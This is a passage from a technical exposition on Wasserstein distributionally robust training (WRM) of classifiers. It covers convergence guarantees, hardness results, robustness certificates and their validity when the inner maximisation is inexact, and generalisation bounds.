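We can check this numerically by adding a parameter $\theta$ to the example, so that its loss becomes $\theta z^2/2$. With $\gamma=2$, the worst-case point is $4/(4-\theta)$ and the surrogate is $2\theta/(4-\theta)$, whose derivative at $\theta=1$ is 8/9. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is $z^2/2$, which is also 8/9 at the worst-case point 4/3. At the unperturbed point, the loss derivative is 1/2.

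Lemma 1 of Sinha and colleagues proves the formula for any penalised loss that is strongly concave in the input with constant $\lambda$, which for the squared distance is $2\gamma-L$. The lemma also bounds how fast things change during training. A unit change in the parameters moves the worst-case input by at most $L_{z\theta}/\lambda$ and changes the surrogate's gradient by at most

$$L_\phi=L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta z}L_{z\theta}}{\lambda}.$$

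Here $L_{\theta\theta}$ is the same bound for the gradient of the ordinary loss, $L_{\theta z}$ limits how much the parameter gradient changes when the input moves, and $L_{z\theta}$ limits how much the input gradient changes when the parameters move. Both bounds grow without limit as $\gamma$ falls towards $L/2$. Near this threshold, a small parameter update could move the worst-case input far, so the gradient computed before the update would be a poor guide to the loss after it.

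When several perturbations tie for the worst case, a step that reduces the loss at one of them can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose two perturbations of an image have losses $1+\theta$ and $1-\theta$, which tie at $\theta=0$. A descent step for the first makes $\theta$ negative, which raises the loss of the second above 1. Mądry and colleagues had used Danskin's theorem, a result on the derivatives of maxima, to argue that any nonzero gradient at a worst-case perturbation gives a descent direction, but this can fail when perturbations tie. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the flaw and a remedy from 2023, Danskin's Descent Direction, which combines the gradients at several adversarial examples.

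Ending the ascent at a point that is not a maximum is also a problem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which the gradient at such a point is zero, so training stops making progress. For the local maxima that PGD finds, Mądry and colleagues make a weaker claim, that a step taken at a genuine adversarial example at least lowers the loss on that example.

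### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Theorem 2 applies to losses that are nonconvex in the parameters, as those of neural networks are. Let $F(\theta)$ be the average robust surrogate over the distribution that supplies the samples. In the 2020 version of the paper, the theorem states that after $T$ updates

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\big]\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L_\phi\Delta_F}{T}}\;+\;\frac{4L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-L_{zz}}\,\epsilon_{\text{in}}.$$

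$\Delta_F$ is the gap between the starting value of $F$ and its lowest possible value, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the sampled gradients, and $L_{zz}$ is the curvature bound $L$. The inner error $\epsilon_{\text{in}}$ is how far the penalised loss at $\hat x$ may fall short of its maximum. The formula uses the paper's convention for the cost, and with the plain squared distance $\gamma-L_{zz}$ becomes $2\gamma-L_{zz}$. The step size is constant at $\sqrt{\Delta_F/(L_\phi T\sigma^2)}$, and $T$ must be at least $L_\phi\Delta_F/\sigma^2$. (The first version of the paper has smaller constants.)

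The first term shrinks at the standard rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth nonconvex function. It bounds the squared gradient, so halving the gradient itself takes 16 times as many updates. The second term is a fixed bias that more updates don't reduce. More ascent steps reduce it quickly. With the squared distance and $\gamma=L$, each extra step cuts the bound on $\epsilon_{\text{in}}$ by a factor of four.

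The theorem guarantees a near-stationary point of $F$, which may not be a global minimum and could even be a saddle point. The bound is on the average over the whole run, so it applies to a randomly chosen update, not specifically to the last one. Sinha and colleagues note that if the loss is also convex in the parameters, the problem can be solved efficiently, again at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

The theorem does not limit the parameters, yet it requires a single set of constants that holds for all of them. Even logistic regression violates this assumption. With weight vector $w$, the curvature of its loss in the input reaches $\|w\|^2/4$, so no finite $L_{zz}$ covers every $w$. The theorem is best understood as a result about training runs whose weights stay in a region where the constants hold. The three steps above do not keep the weights there, although weight regularisation or a limit on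 the weights could.

### Networks with kinks

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,x)$, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. No finite $L$ allows such a jump, so no value of $\gamma$ guarantees that the worst-case perturbation can be found.

Let the loss be $\max(0,z)$, with a data point at $z=-0.05$ and $\gamma=2.5$. The slope at the data point is zero, so gradient ascent stays there and returns a surrogate of 0. But the penalised loss is highest at $z=0.15$, where subtracting the penalty of 0.1 from the loss of 0.15 gives a surrogate of 0.05. In general, gradient ascent misses this peak whenever the data point lies less than $1/(4\gamma)$ below the kink at $z=0$. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks this interval but does not eliminate it.

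The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals $x$ for positive inputs and $e^x-1$ for negative ones, so its slope changes gradually, at a rate of at most 1. If an ELU replaces the ReLU in the example, the ascent reaches 0.14 in one step and the peak at 0.15 in the next. Sinha and colleagues recommend ELUs or other smooth units for this reason.

Sinha and colleagues also compared ELUs and ReLUs on the toy problem of classifying points in the plane as inside or outside a circle. With ELUs and $\gamma=2$, the penalised loss was strongly concave over the training data, and WRM learned a symmetric boundary. With ReLUs, the boundary was lopsided. They attribute this to the lack of a guarantee for ReLUs, but comparing one tiny network of each kind can't separate the effect of reliable ascent from other effects of changing the unit.

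### What NP-hardness does and doesn't show

Lemma 2 of Sinha and colleagues shows that when each pixel may vary within a fixed interval, there are ReLU networks for which finding the perturbation with the highest loss is NP-hard. An algorithm that could do this for every network in time polynomial in the number of inputs would also solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

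The main step comes from Katz and co-authors, who showed in *Reluplex* (2017) how to turn the logic problem 3-SAT into a question about a ReLU network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

$$1-\max\big(0,\;1-a-b-(1-c)\big)$$

is 1 if this condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can add up one such expression per condition and use further ReLUs to reward inputs that are exactly 0 or 1. Its highest possible output then reveals whether all the conditions can hold together.

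This proves that hard networks exist, but not that networks trained on real data are among them. Katz and co-authors used *Reluplex*, an exact verification method, on the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. In the worst case, such a method must split the problem at each ReLU to treat its two linear pieces separately, and each split doubles the number of combinations. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that in many cases these splits aren't needed.

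The lemma also concerns a hard limit on each pixel, whereas WRM solves a penalised problem. This difference does little to make the problem easier for ReLU networks, because multiplying a network's loss by a large enough constant makes any fixed penalty negligible. Smoothness alone is not enough either, because a smooth network with very steep units can closely imitate a ReLU network, although its $L$ is then very large. The problem becomes easy only when $\gamma$ is large compared with $L$, which may limit WRM to very small perturbations.

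### Small penalties and the max norm

Ascent can also fail on a smooth loss if $\gamma$ is too small. For example, the loss $1-\cos z$ has $L=1$. With a data point at 0 and $\gamma$ above 1/2, the adversary's best choice is to stay at 0. At $\gamma=0.3$, the penalised loss has two equal peaks of height 0.26 near $\pm1.66$. But its slope at 0 is still zero, so an ascent that starts at the data point stays there and returns 0. Training then uses the unperturbed point, and the computed surrogate is too low to serve as part of an upper bound. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that for small $\gamma$ WRM becomes a heuristic like other methods.

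A different transport cost, such as the squared max norm, can remove the guarantee for every $\gamma$. This cost is a natural choice because the adversarial training literature usually limits the max norm of perturbations. If a perturbation changes the first pixel of a two-pixel image by 1 and the second by $t$, the cost is 1 for any $t$ between $-1$ and 1. Subtracting $\gamma$ times the cost therefore adds no curvature in the direction of $t$, so if the loss curves upward there, the penalised loss does too, however large $\gamma$ is.

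Plain gradient ascent also works poorly with this cost. The squared max norm has a nonzero slope only for the pixels tied for the largest change, so each step restrains at most a few pixels. Sinha and colleagues propose a proximal method, which takes an ascent step on the loss alone, sorts the pixel changes by size, computes a threshold from them, and cuts every larger change back to that threshold. They present the method as a heuristic, and Theorem 2 doesn't cover it.

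### One ascent step per update

Theorem 2 is stated in terms of parameter updates, each of which includes a complete inner ascent. Gradient descent-ascent is simpler, taking one ascent step for the adversary per descent step for the parameters, but it can fail even on easy problems. For $\min_x\max_y xy$, whose solution is $(0,0)$, each simultaneous step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so the iterates spiral outwards.

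*Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) proves that the scheme works if the problem is smooth and strongly concave for the adversary, and if the parameters move much more slowly than the adversary. Let $\kappa$ be the problem's overall smoothness constant divided by its strong-concavity constant. When the parameters move a distance $d$, the adversary's best response moves by at most $\kappa d$, so a single ascent step can track it if $d$ is small. The proof uses parameter steps smaller than the ascent steps by a factor of about $16\kappa^2$.

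To reduce the gradient of the worst-case objective to size $s$, the method needs on the order of $\kappa^2/s^2$ gradient evaluations, or $\kappa^3/s^4$ when it samples the gradients. If the problem is concave but not strongly concave, these counts become $1/s^6$ and $1/s^8$. The method therefore needs many more evaluations near the threshold. If the input curvature dominates, $\kappa$ for WRM is about $(2\gamma+L)/(2\gamma-L)$, so lowering $\gamma$ from $L$ to $0.55L$ raises $\kappa$ from 3 to 21 and $\kappa^2$ from 9 to 441.

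A single loop isn't clearly better for WRM. Lin and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $\sqrt\kappa/s^2$ for gradient-based methods with exact gradients, and several methods with an inner loop match it up to logarithmic factors. A single-loop WRM would also have to store a perturbed copy of every training image so that the ascent could resume from it. Lin and colleagues extend their results to functions with kinks, but they still require the adversary's objective to be concave, which it isn't in the ReLU example above.

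The inner problem can also be concave without a large penalty. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) trains a network on 20 MNIST digits, each with 10 fixed candidate images, and lets the adversary choose only the weights on those candidates. The objective is linear in the weights, hence concave. The experiment measures optimisation speed and doesn't test robustness to unrestricted perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lets the adversary choose a probability distribution over perturbations, which makes the inner problem linear for any network. However, this requires an infinite-dimensional search, like the search over distributions that duality was meant to avoid.

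### Training without concavity

Three papers from 2026 show how much harder the general problem is. They study the modest goal of finding parameters and a perturbation at which neither side can improve much by a small move. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that finding such a pair is PPAD-hard when the two sides' permitted ranges are independent, as in adversarial training. Earlier proofs needed constraints that tied the two sides together. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known polynomial-time algorithm, and its best-known member is computing a Nash equilibrium.

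That result assumes that PPAD problems are hard. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) later proved a result without that assumption. For min-max problems, any algorithm that only evaluates the function and its gradient needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension or in the inverse of the accuracy. For ordinary nonconvex minimisation, a number proportional to the inverse square of the accuracy is enough.

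The functions in this proof are smooth, so replacing ReLUs with ELUs does not by itself avoid the hardness. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPAD-hardness holds even for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms. A large enough squared penalty on the adversary's variables would make any of these quadratics concave in those variables, and so tractable, but it would also change the problem. As with 3-SAT, the hard cases are constructed, and the theorems don't predict how training behaves on a typical network.

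Positive results without concavity rely on some other special structure. For logistic regression with labels $y=\pm1$ and a max-norm limit of $\epsilon$, the inner problem isn't concave, but its solution has a formula. The worst-case loss is

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_1)\big),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This is convex in $w$, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses that convexity to analyse gradient descent on it.

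For nonlinear models, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that the training loss falls below any chosen level after a number of steps inversely proportional to that level. The proof assumes simplified data consisting of a signal of known strength in noise. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) shows convergence when the objective is convex-concave in the networks' outputs, though not in their weights. It lists generating adversarial examples as an application "under appropriate conditions" on the network and the loss.

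Smoothing methods address the nonconcave problem more directly. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) uses as its first example a version of adversarial training in which all images share one perturbation. It identifies the inner problem as the bottleneck, because even approximating the gradient of the worst-case loss typically requires a global maximisation. The standard approach replaces the set of perturbations with a random sample of them. This may be practical for a single shared perturbation of low dimension, but the number of samples needed to cover a region grows exponentially with its dimension, and an MNIST image has 784 dimensions.

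## What does the robustness certificate state, and when is it valid?

Take a trained network with fixed parameters $\theta$ and a known dataset $z_1,\dots,z_n$, and let $Q$ give each data point weight $1/n$. For every penalty $\gamma\ge0$ and every radius $\rho\ge0$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i).$$

The right side is WRM's certificate. Computing it takes one search per data point for the worst penalised perturbation, and the resulting average surrogate can be reused for every radius $\rho$. The value of $\gamma$ can differ from the one used in training and need not be the best one for $\rho$.

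This is weak duality, the half of the duality theorem that holds for any $\gamma$. Probability plays no part, since the dataset is fixed. (A bound for the population behind the data needs an extra statistical term.)

### The radius at which the bound is exact

Let $T(z_i)$ be the worst penalised perturbation of $z_i$. The achieved radius $\hat\rho$ is the average cost of these moves, and at that radius the certificate equals the worst-case loss:

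$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\gamma\hat\rho\;=\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;T(z_i))\;=\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\hat\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

Each surrogate is the loss at the perturbed point minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost of the perturbation, so adding $\gamma\hat\rho$ to the average surrogate gives the average loss at the perturbed points. The perturbed dataset is itself a distribution within radius $\hat\rho$, so the worst-case loss is at least this average. The certificate also bounds the worst-case loss above by this average, so the two are equal.

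At other radii the bound is usually loose. In the earlier example, with loss $z^2/2$, a data point at 1 and $\gamma=2$, the certificate is $2\rho+2/3$ and the true worst case is $(1+\sqrt\rho)^2/2$. At $\rho=1$ these are 2.67 and 2. The gap between them is

$$\tfrac32\big(\sqrt\rho-\tfrac13\big)^2,$$

which vanishes only at $\hat\rho=1/9$.

The gap is also positive at $\rho=0$, where the certificate is 0.67 and the ordinary loss is 0.5. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li et al., 2022) calls a bound "faithful" if it approaches the true average loss as the radius shrinks to zero. WRM's certificate is generally not faithful when $\gamma$ is fixed.

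Computing the certificate at several values of $\gamma$ and keeping the lowest result is an easy way to improve it. For a fixed dataset, the lowest of any number of valid bounds is still valid. In the example, $\gamma=1$ gives exactly 2 at $\rho=1$. But large radii require small values of $\gamma$, which may lie outside the tractable regime for a neural network.

The certificate is valid at every radius, but at large radii it can be too loose to be useful. In the earlier example with loss $1-\cos z$ and a data point at 0, the surrogate is 0 throughout the tractable regime, $\gamma>1/2$, so the best available certificate is just above $\rho/2$. At $\rho=1$ this is 0.50, close to the true worst case of 0.46. At $\rho=\pi^2$ it is 4.9, although the loss never exceeds 2.

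### Certifying a test set

Because the bound holds for any reference distribution, Sinha and colleagues also apply it to a test set. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ now be the test examples and $Q$ their distribution. The certificate, with the average surrogate computed on these examples, bounds the right side of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\sup_{c(z,z_i)\le\rho}\ell(\theta;z)\;\le\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)],$$

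and therefore the left side too. The left side is the average loss when an adversary may move every test point at a cost of up to $\rho$. Such moves keep the average cost within $\rho$, so the distributional bound covers them.

However, a guarantee against per-point moves does not protect against an adversary with an average budget. In the earlier example, where the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at distance 2, an adversary who can move each point by at most 1 cannot raise the loss, but one with an average budget of $\rho=1$ can raise the average loss to 1/4.

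Chu compares Wasserstein distances of every order. If the radius is held fixed in units of distance, raising the order never increases the worst-case loss. WRM's certificate is for order 2, so it also covers every higher order, including infinite order, where each point can move no farther than the radius. It doesn't cover order 1, which allows a smaller share of the data to move farther.

For someone who only cares about a per-point limit, this extra coverage makes the bound looser (4.44 instead of 4.27 in the earlier example with two data points). The certificate is looser still if $\gamma$ doesn't match the chosen radius.

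The test-set version also needs a label for each example. The bound limits the loss relative to the truth if those labels are correct, but it limits only how sensitive the network's predictions are if those predictions are used as the labels. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) similarly note in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* that pointwise guarantees can certify that a prediction stays the same even when it is wrong.

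Sinha and colleagues concede that their bounds for unseen data may be too large for security-critical use, and they say that their test-set bound holds regardless. This is mathematically correct, but using the test-set bound requires computing a maximum.

### What happens if the search misses the maximum

Gradient ascent returns some point $\hat z_i$ and the penalised loss there, which is never greater than the surrogate. Any errors therefore add up across data points and lower the computed certificate, which may then be too small to be a valid upper bound.

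Let $\tilde\rho$ be the average cost of moving the data to the points that the ascent found. At this radius, the computed certificate is the average loss at those points. Since the altered dataset lies within radius $\tilde\rho$, this number is a *lower* bound on the worst-case loss. If the ascent found every maximum, it is also an upper bound. Otherwise it is only the result of an attack, like the PGD error rates discussed earlier. We can't tell from the number alone which case applies.

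With the loss $1-\cos z$ and $\gamma=0.3$, ascent never leaves the data point and returns a surrogate of 0. The computed certificate at $\rho=1$ is then 0.30, which is false because moving the point by 1 gives a loss of 0.46. The true surrogate is 0.26, which gives a valid bound of 0.56.

An inexact inner maximum matters less in training than in certification, because a certificate that is even slightly too low is false. In the convergence theorem, the inexactness adds a bias to the gradient bound, and a small bias does little harm.

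Sinha and colleagues plot their certificate against worst-case test loss for the toy circle problem and for MNIST. They computed the certificate from the training data, without its statistical term. For the test curve, they ran the penalised attack on the test set at many values of $\gamma$ and recorded the loss and average transport cost for each value. On the toy problem, the certificate was almost tight near the achieved radius, and they report that it also held at other radii.

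However, both curves rely on gradient ascent. If the ascent misses a peak, both can be too low, so their agreement doesn't show that the certificate is a true upper bound. The MNIST certificate is also in doubt because the 2020 version of the paper describes this experiment as run "in an unprincipled manner", without requiring that $\gamma$ make the inner problem concave. The MNIST plot is good evidence about the attack tested, but it doesn't prove a bound for all perturbations.

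A levelling-off of the loss during ascent also doesn't prove that the inner problem has been solved, because the ascent could have reached a local maximum below the global one. In a later experiment on photographs of dogs, Sinha and colleagues plotted the average penalised loss over the ascent steps and took its convergence as a sign that they had solved the inner problem. Their conclusion is sound because $\gamma$ was far above a curvature bound they had computed for the layers being attacked.

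### Correcting for an unfinished ascent

Inside the tractable regime, the shortfall has a computable limit. Let $g$ be the penalised loss for one data point, with strong-concavity constant $\lambda$ (as before, $2\gamma-L$ for squared Euclidean cost). At any point $z'$, $g$ lies below its tangent plane at $\hat z$ by at least $\lambda\|z'-\hat z\|^2/2$. The resulting upper limit on $g(z')$ is largest at $z'=\hat z+\nabla g(\hat z)/\lambda$, and its value there gives

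$$\phi_\gamma\;\le\;g(\hat z)+\frac{\|\nabla g(\hat z)\|^2}{2\lambda}.$$

So a valid certificate is $\gamma\rho$ plus the average, over the data, of the sum of the penalised loss found and this correction. The loss and the correction can both be computed at the point where the ascent stopped, without knowing where the maximum is.

In the quadratic example with $\gamma=2$, one ascent step moves the data point from 1 to 1.25. The penalised loss there is 0.656, so the uncorrected certificate at $\rho=1/9$ is 0.878, slightly below the true worst case of 0.889. The gradient at 1.25 is 0.25 and $\lambda$ is 3, so the correction is $0.0625/6\approx0.010$. Adding it gives the exact worst case here because the penalised loss has curvature $-3$everywhere, but in general the correction overshoots.

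*Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) gives a bound of the same form for networks whose output is a convex function of the input. The task is to minimise a strongly convex objective, and the gap to the minimum is at most a squared residual divided by twice the convexity constant, where the residual accounts for limits on the input.

Those limits also affect the correction for images. If a pixel is already black and the gradient points towards making it darker, that component of the gradient is not zero even at the true maximum. Including it makes the correction larger than necessary, though still valid. Leaving out all components that point outside the permitted pixel range gives a smaller correction that is also valid.

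The size of the correction depends on how far $\gamma$ is above the threshold. If the pixel limits don't interfere, each ascent step with step size $1/(2\gamma)$ multiplies the gradient by at most $L/(2\gamma)$. At $\gamma=L$, 15 steps therefore shrink the correction by a factor of at least a billion. At $\gamma=0.55L$, the correction for the same gradient starts ten times as large, and 15 steps may leave 6% of it.

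The bound is valid without the ascent, which only makes it tighter. At the unperturbed input the penalty has zero gradient, so the correction is $\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2/(4\gamma-2L)$, the upper limit given earlier on the rise from loss to surrogate. The bound does require a valid value of $L$, because an underestimate makes $\lambda$ too large and the correction too small.

### Why checking curvature at the data points is not enough

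Sinha and colleagues suggest a second-derivative check, but it shows only that the penalised loss curves downward in some neighbourhood of each data point, and this neighbourhood may be very small.

The smooth ReLU approximation $\log(1+e^{100z})/100$ shows how the check can mislead. With $\gamma=2.5$, the penalised loss is concave wherever the curvature of the loss is below 5. At a data point of $-0.05$ the curvature is 0.7, so the check passes. Ascent from there stops at about $-0.048$, where the curvature is 0.8 and the check passes again. The gradient of the penalised loss is zero at that point, so the correction is also zero.

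But near $z=0$ the curvature rises to 25. Past this region, at $z=0.15$, the penalised loss has another peak of height 0.05, whereas the ascent found a value of almost 0. At $\rho=0.04$ the computed certificate is 0.10, but the true worst-case loss is 0.15. The certificate is therefore wrong even though every test at the data point and at the endpoint succeeded.

The inequality behind the correction relates the returned point to the true maximum, so the curvature bound must hold along the whole line between them. The bound therefore has to cover a region that is certain to contain the maximum. Checking more points along the ascent path isn't enough, because the path may lead away from the maximum.

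That region can be smaller than the whole input space. If the loss is always between 0 and $M$, a worst-case perturbation has a transport cost of at most $M/\gamma$, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible increase in the loss. Sinha and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs. When the transport cost is squared Euclidean distance, it is enough to bound the curvature within a distance of $\sqrt{M/\gamma}$ of each data point. This region is still large. If $M$ were 5 and $\gamma$ were 0.37, about the value in the MNIST experiment, the distance would be 3.7, while the average MNIST image has a Euclidean norm of 9.2.

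### Ways to bound the curvature everywhere

An appendix to *Fantastic Four* (2019) states the requirement for a related certificate, which measures how far an input is from a classifier's decision boundary. The certificate minimises half the squared distance from the input plus a multiplier $\eta$ times the network's output. If the eigenvalues of the output's second-derivative matrix lie between $m$ and $K$ at every input, this problem is strictly convex for $-1/K<\eta<-1/m$. Dividing WRM's penalised loss by $2\gamma$ and changing its sign gives the same expression with $\eta=-1/(2\gamma)$, so the lower limit on $\eta$ becomes the condition $\gamma>K/2$.

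A proven bound can be far above the real curvature, and *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) states that its certificate then becomes vacuous. To address this, the paper adds the curvature bound to the training objective as a penalty, which reduced the bound considerably with little or no loss of performance.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses a bound on how much the gradient can differ between one given input and any other point, relative to the distance between them. This bound can be smaller than $L$, which has to hold for every pair of points. It justifies the correction at the unperturbed input, so it gives a valid certificate without finding the maximum, although it doesn't guarantee that the penalised loss is concave.

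Yang and colleagues limit the curvature another way, by averaging the loss over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the input. If the original loss lies between 0 and $M$, the gradient of the averaged loss is $2M/\sigma^2$-Lipschitz over the whole input space, even for a ReLU network. With $M=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the bound is 200, so any $\gamma$ above 100 makes the inner problem concave.

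This certificate concerns the loss averaged over the noise, and its transport cost includes the noise. On a 784-pixel image, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ has an expected cost of 7.84 even without an adversarial perturbation. In practice, the exact average is replaced by an average over a finite number of noise samples. A finite average of losses with kinks still has kinks, so the curvature bound doesn't apply to the function that the computer maximises.

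Weber and colleagues argue that WRM's certificate is tractable only for small networks, because curvature bounds quickly become intractable or vacuous for larger ones. Their own certificate needs no inner maximisation. It uses only the loss's mean, variance and upper limit, so the network can be a black box.

They do this by measuring shifts with the Hellinger distance, which has the same drawback here as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Hellinger distance reaches its maximum of 1 when no altered image is identical to an original one, however small the changes. The Hellinger certificate therefore cannot replace WRM's when the threat is a small perturbation of every image.

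## Does robustness measured on training data carry over to new data?

A certificate computed on the training set bounds the average loss over distributions near that set. New images come from the population behind it, $P_0$, and training has fitted the parameters to the training images in particular. Theorem 3 of Sinha and colleagues allows for this with an extra error term. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every parameter setting $\theta$ and every radius $\rho$ satisfy

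$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_i)+\epsilon_n(t),$$

$$\epsilon_n(t)=\gamma b_1\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(\mathcal F,Mu)}\,du\;+\;b_2M\sqrt{\frac tn}.$$

Here $M$ bounds the size of the loss, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants whose values the paper doesn't give. $N(\mathcal F,Mu)$ is a covering number of the set $\mathcal F$ of loss functions, which has one member for each $\theta$. At the achieved radius, the first two terms equal the worst-case loss around the training set, so the bound adds only $\epsilon_n(t)$ to account for moving from the sample to the population.

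The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded, which holds for cross-entropy only if the weights are also bounded. It doesn't assume that the loss is smooth, so it also applies to ReLU networks, though smoothness matters for computing the surrogate.

### Covering numbers

If a function is chosen before seeing the data, its average loss on a random sample is a reliable estimate of its population average. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a sample of 60,000 images, the sample average is at most 0.005 below the population average with 95% confidence. Training, however, uses the images to choose among infinitely many functions, and some of them may do well on these images by luck.

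A cover is a finite list of functions such that every function in the set is within $u$ of one on the list, at every input. The covering number $N$ is the length of the shortest such list. The chance that at least one function on the list looks misleadingly good on the training data is at most $N$ times the chance for a single function, which raises the error from $\sqrt{\log(20)/2n}$ to $\sqrt{\log(20N)/2n}$. The error depends on $N$ only through its logarithm, so a list of a million functions gives an error of just 0.012.

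The list of possible functions is far longer for a neural network. With ten settings for each of 100,000 parameters, it contains $10^{100{,}000}$ functions. The error term then rises to 1.39, which gives no useful guarantee because the loss can't exceed 1.

The adversary doesn't make the list any longer. If two loss functions differ by at most $u$ at every input, their surrogates also differ by at most $u$, because both subtract the same penalty. For a fixed $\gamma$, a cover of the losses therefore gives a cover of the surrogates, even though the adversary can choose any distribution. (By this argument, the factor of $\gamma$ in the printed error term is unnecessary when $\gamma$ is fixed.)

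The functions have to be close at every input, including inputs unlike any training example, because the adversary can move data there. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) illustrates this with two models and data spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model has a loss of 1 at every input. The other has zero loss on inputs below 1 but a large loss on inputs from 1 to 2.

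Suppose the large loss is 100 and the adversary has an order-2 radius of 0.01. The second model's worst-case loss on the population is then 6.7, so the first model is the robust choice. But with 20 training examples, robust training picks the fragile second model whenever no example lies within 0.1 of the jump, which happens 12% of the time. In those cases, the problem can't be detected from the training data.

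### How large the error term is

If the loss changes at a rate of at most $L_\theta$ as the parameters change, and there are $d$ parameters, the error term simplifies to

$$\epsilon_n(t)=b_1\sqrt{\frac{d\,(L_\theta D+M_0)}{n}}+b_2\,(L_\theta D+M_0)\sqrt{\frac tn},$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the set of permitted parameters and $M_0$ bounds the loss at one of them. The main factor is $\sqrt{d/n}$. For 100,000 parameters and 60,000 images, the size of the MNIST training set, it is 1.29 before any constants. By comparison, a network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 2.30. Reducing $\sqrt{d/n}$ to 0.1 would take 10 million images, and the constants would raise that number further.

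The bound is therefore uninformative for deep networks, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to its dependence on covering numbers and dimension. One reason is that the theorem covers every parameter setting at once, including settings that training would never reach.

The theorem is also stated for all $\gamma$ simultaneously, but its proof gives the argument for only one value. This matters to anyone who computes the certificate at several values of $\gamma$ and keeps the lowest result. Lee and Raginsky prove a bound that lets $\gamma$ be chosen after seeing the data, but it replaces $\gamma\rho$ with $(\gamma+1)\rho$ and adds $M\sqrt{\log(\gamma+1)/n}$. For a short list of values fixed in advance, increasing $t$ by the logarithm of the list's length is enough.

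### Whether the achieved radius carries over

Theorem 4 of Sinha and colleagues limits the gap between the achieved radius $\hat\rho$ on the training set and the same quantity on the population. In the form that appears in the proof, the probability that the gap exceeds $s$ for any $\theta$ is at most

$$2\,N\!\Big(\Theta,\;\frac{(\gamma-L)\,s}{4L_cL_{z\theta}}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n s^2}{32L_c^2M_z^2}\Big).$$

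The cover is a list of parameter settings chosen so that every setting in $\Theta$ is within the stated distance of one on the list. $L_c$ limits how fast the transport cost changes as a point moves, $M_z$ bounds the norm of the inputs, and $L_{z\theta}$ again limits how much the input gradient changes with the parameters. If the transport cost is the plain squared distance, $\gamma-L$ becomes $2\gamma-L$.

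Worst-case inputs change more with $\theta$ when $\gamma$ is near the threshold, so the list has to be finer there. Halving $\gamma-L$ can multiply the list's length by $2^d$, which adds $0.69d$ to its logarithm. When $\gamma$ is at or below the threshold, there is no bound. A larger $\gamma$ improves the bound but shrinks the perturbations it describes.

Theorem 4 is no more informative than Theorem 3 for a deep network. Its assumptions keep every transport cost below $2L_cM_z$. Even if each of 100,000 parameters added only 1 to the logarithm of the covering number, the probability bound for 60,000 images would stay above 1 until $s$ reached $7.3L_cM_z$, more than three times that limit. The theorem also requires $\gamma$ to exceed the curvature bound for every parameter setting in $\Theta$, which Sinha and colleagues did not ensure in their main MNIST experiment.

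### Waiting for the sample to resemble the population

Another approach uses the distance between the population and the training set, so it doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Suppose their order-2 Wasserstein distance is at most $\varepsilon_n$. By the triangle inequality, every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the population is then within $\varepsilon+\varepsilon_n$ of the training set, so a certificate for the larger radius covers it. The argument holds for every network at once.

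However, $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks very slowly. Lee and Raginsky cite a 2015 result of Fournier and Guillin that gives a rate of about $n^{-1/m}$ when the data has many dimensions $m$. For 784 pixels and 60,000 images, this rate is 0.99, barely below its value of 1 for a single image. Halving it would take about $10^{236}$ times as many images.

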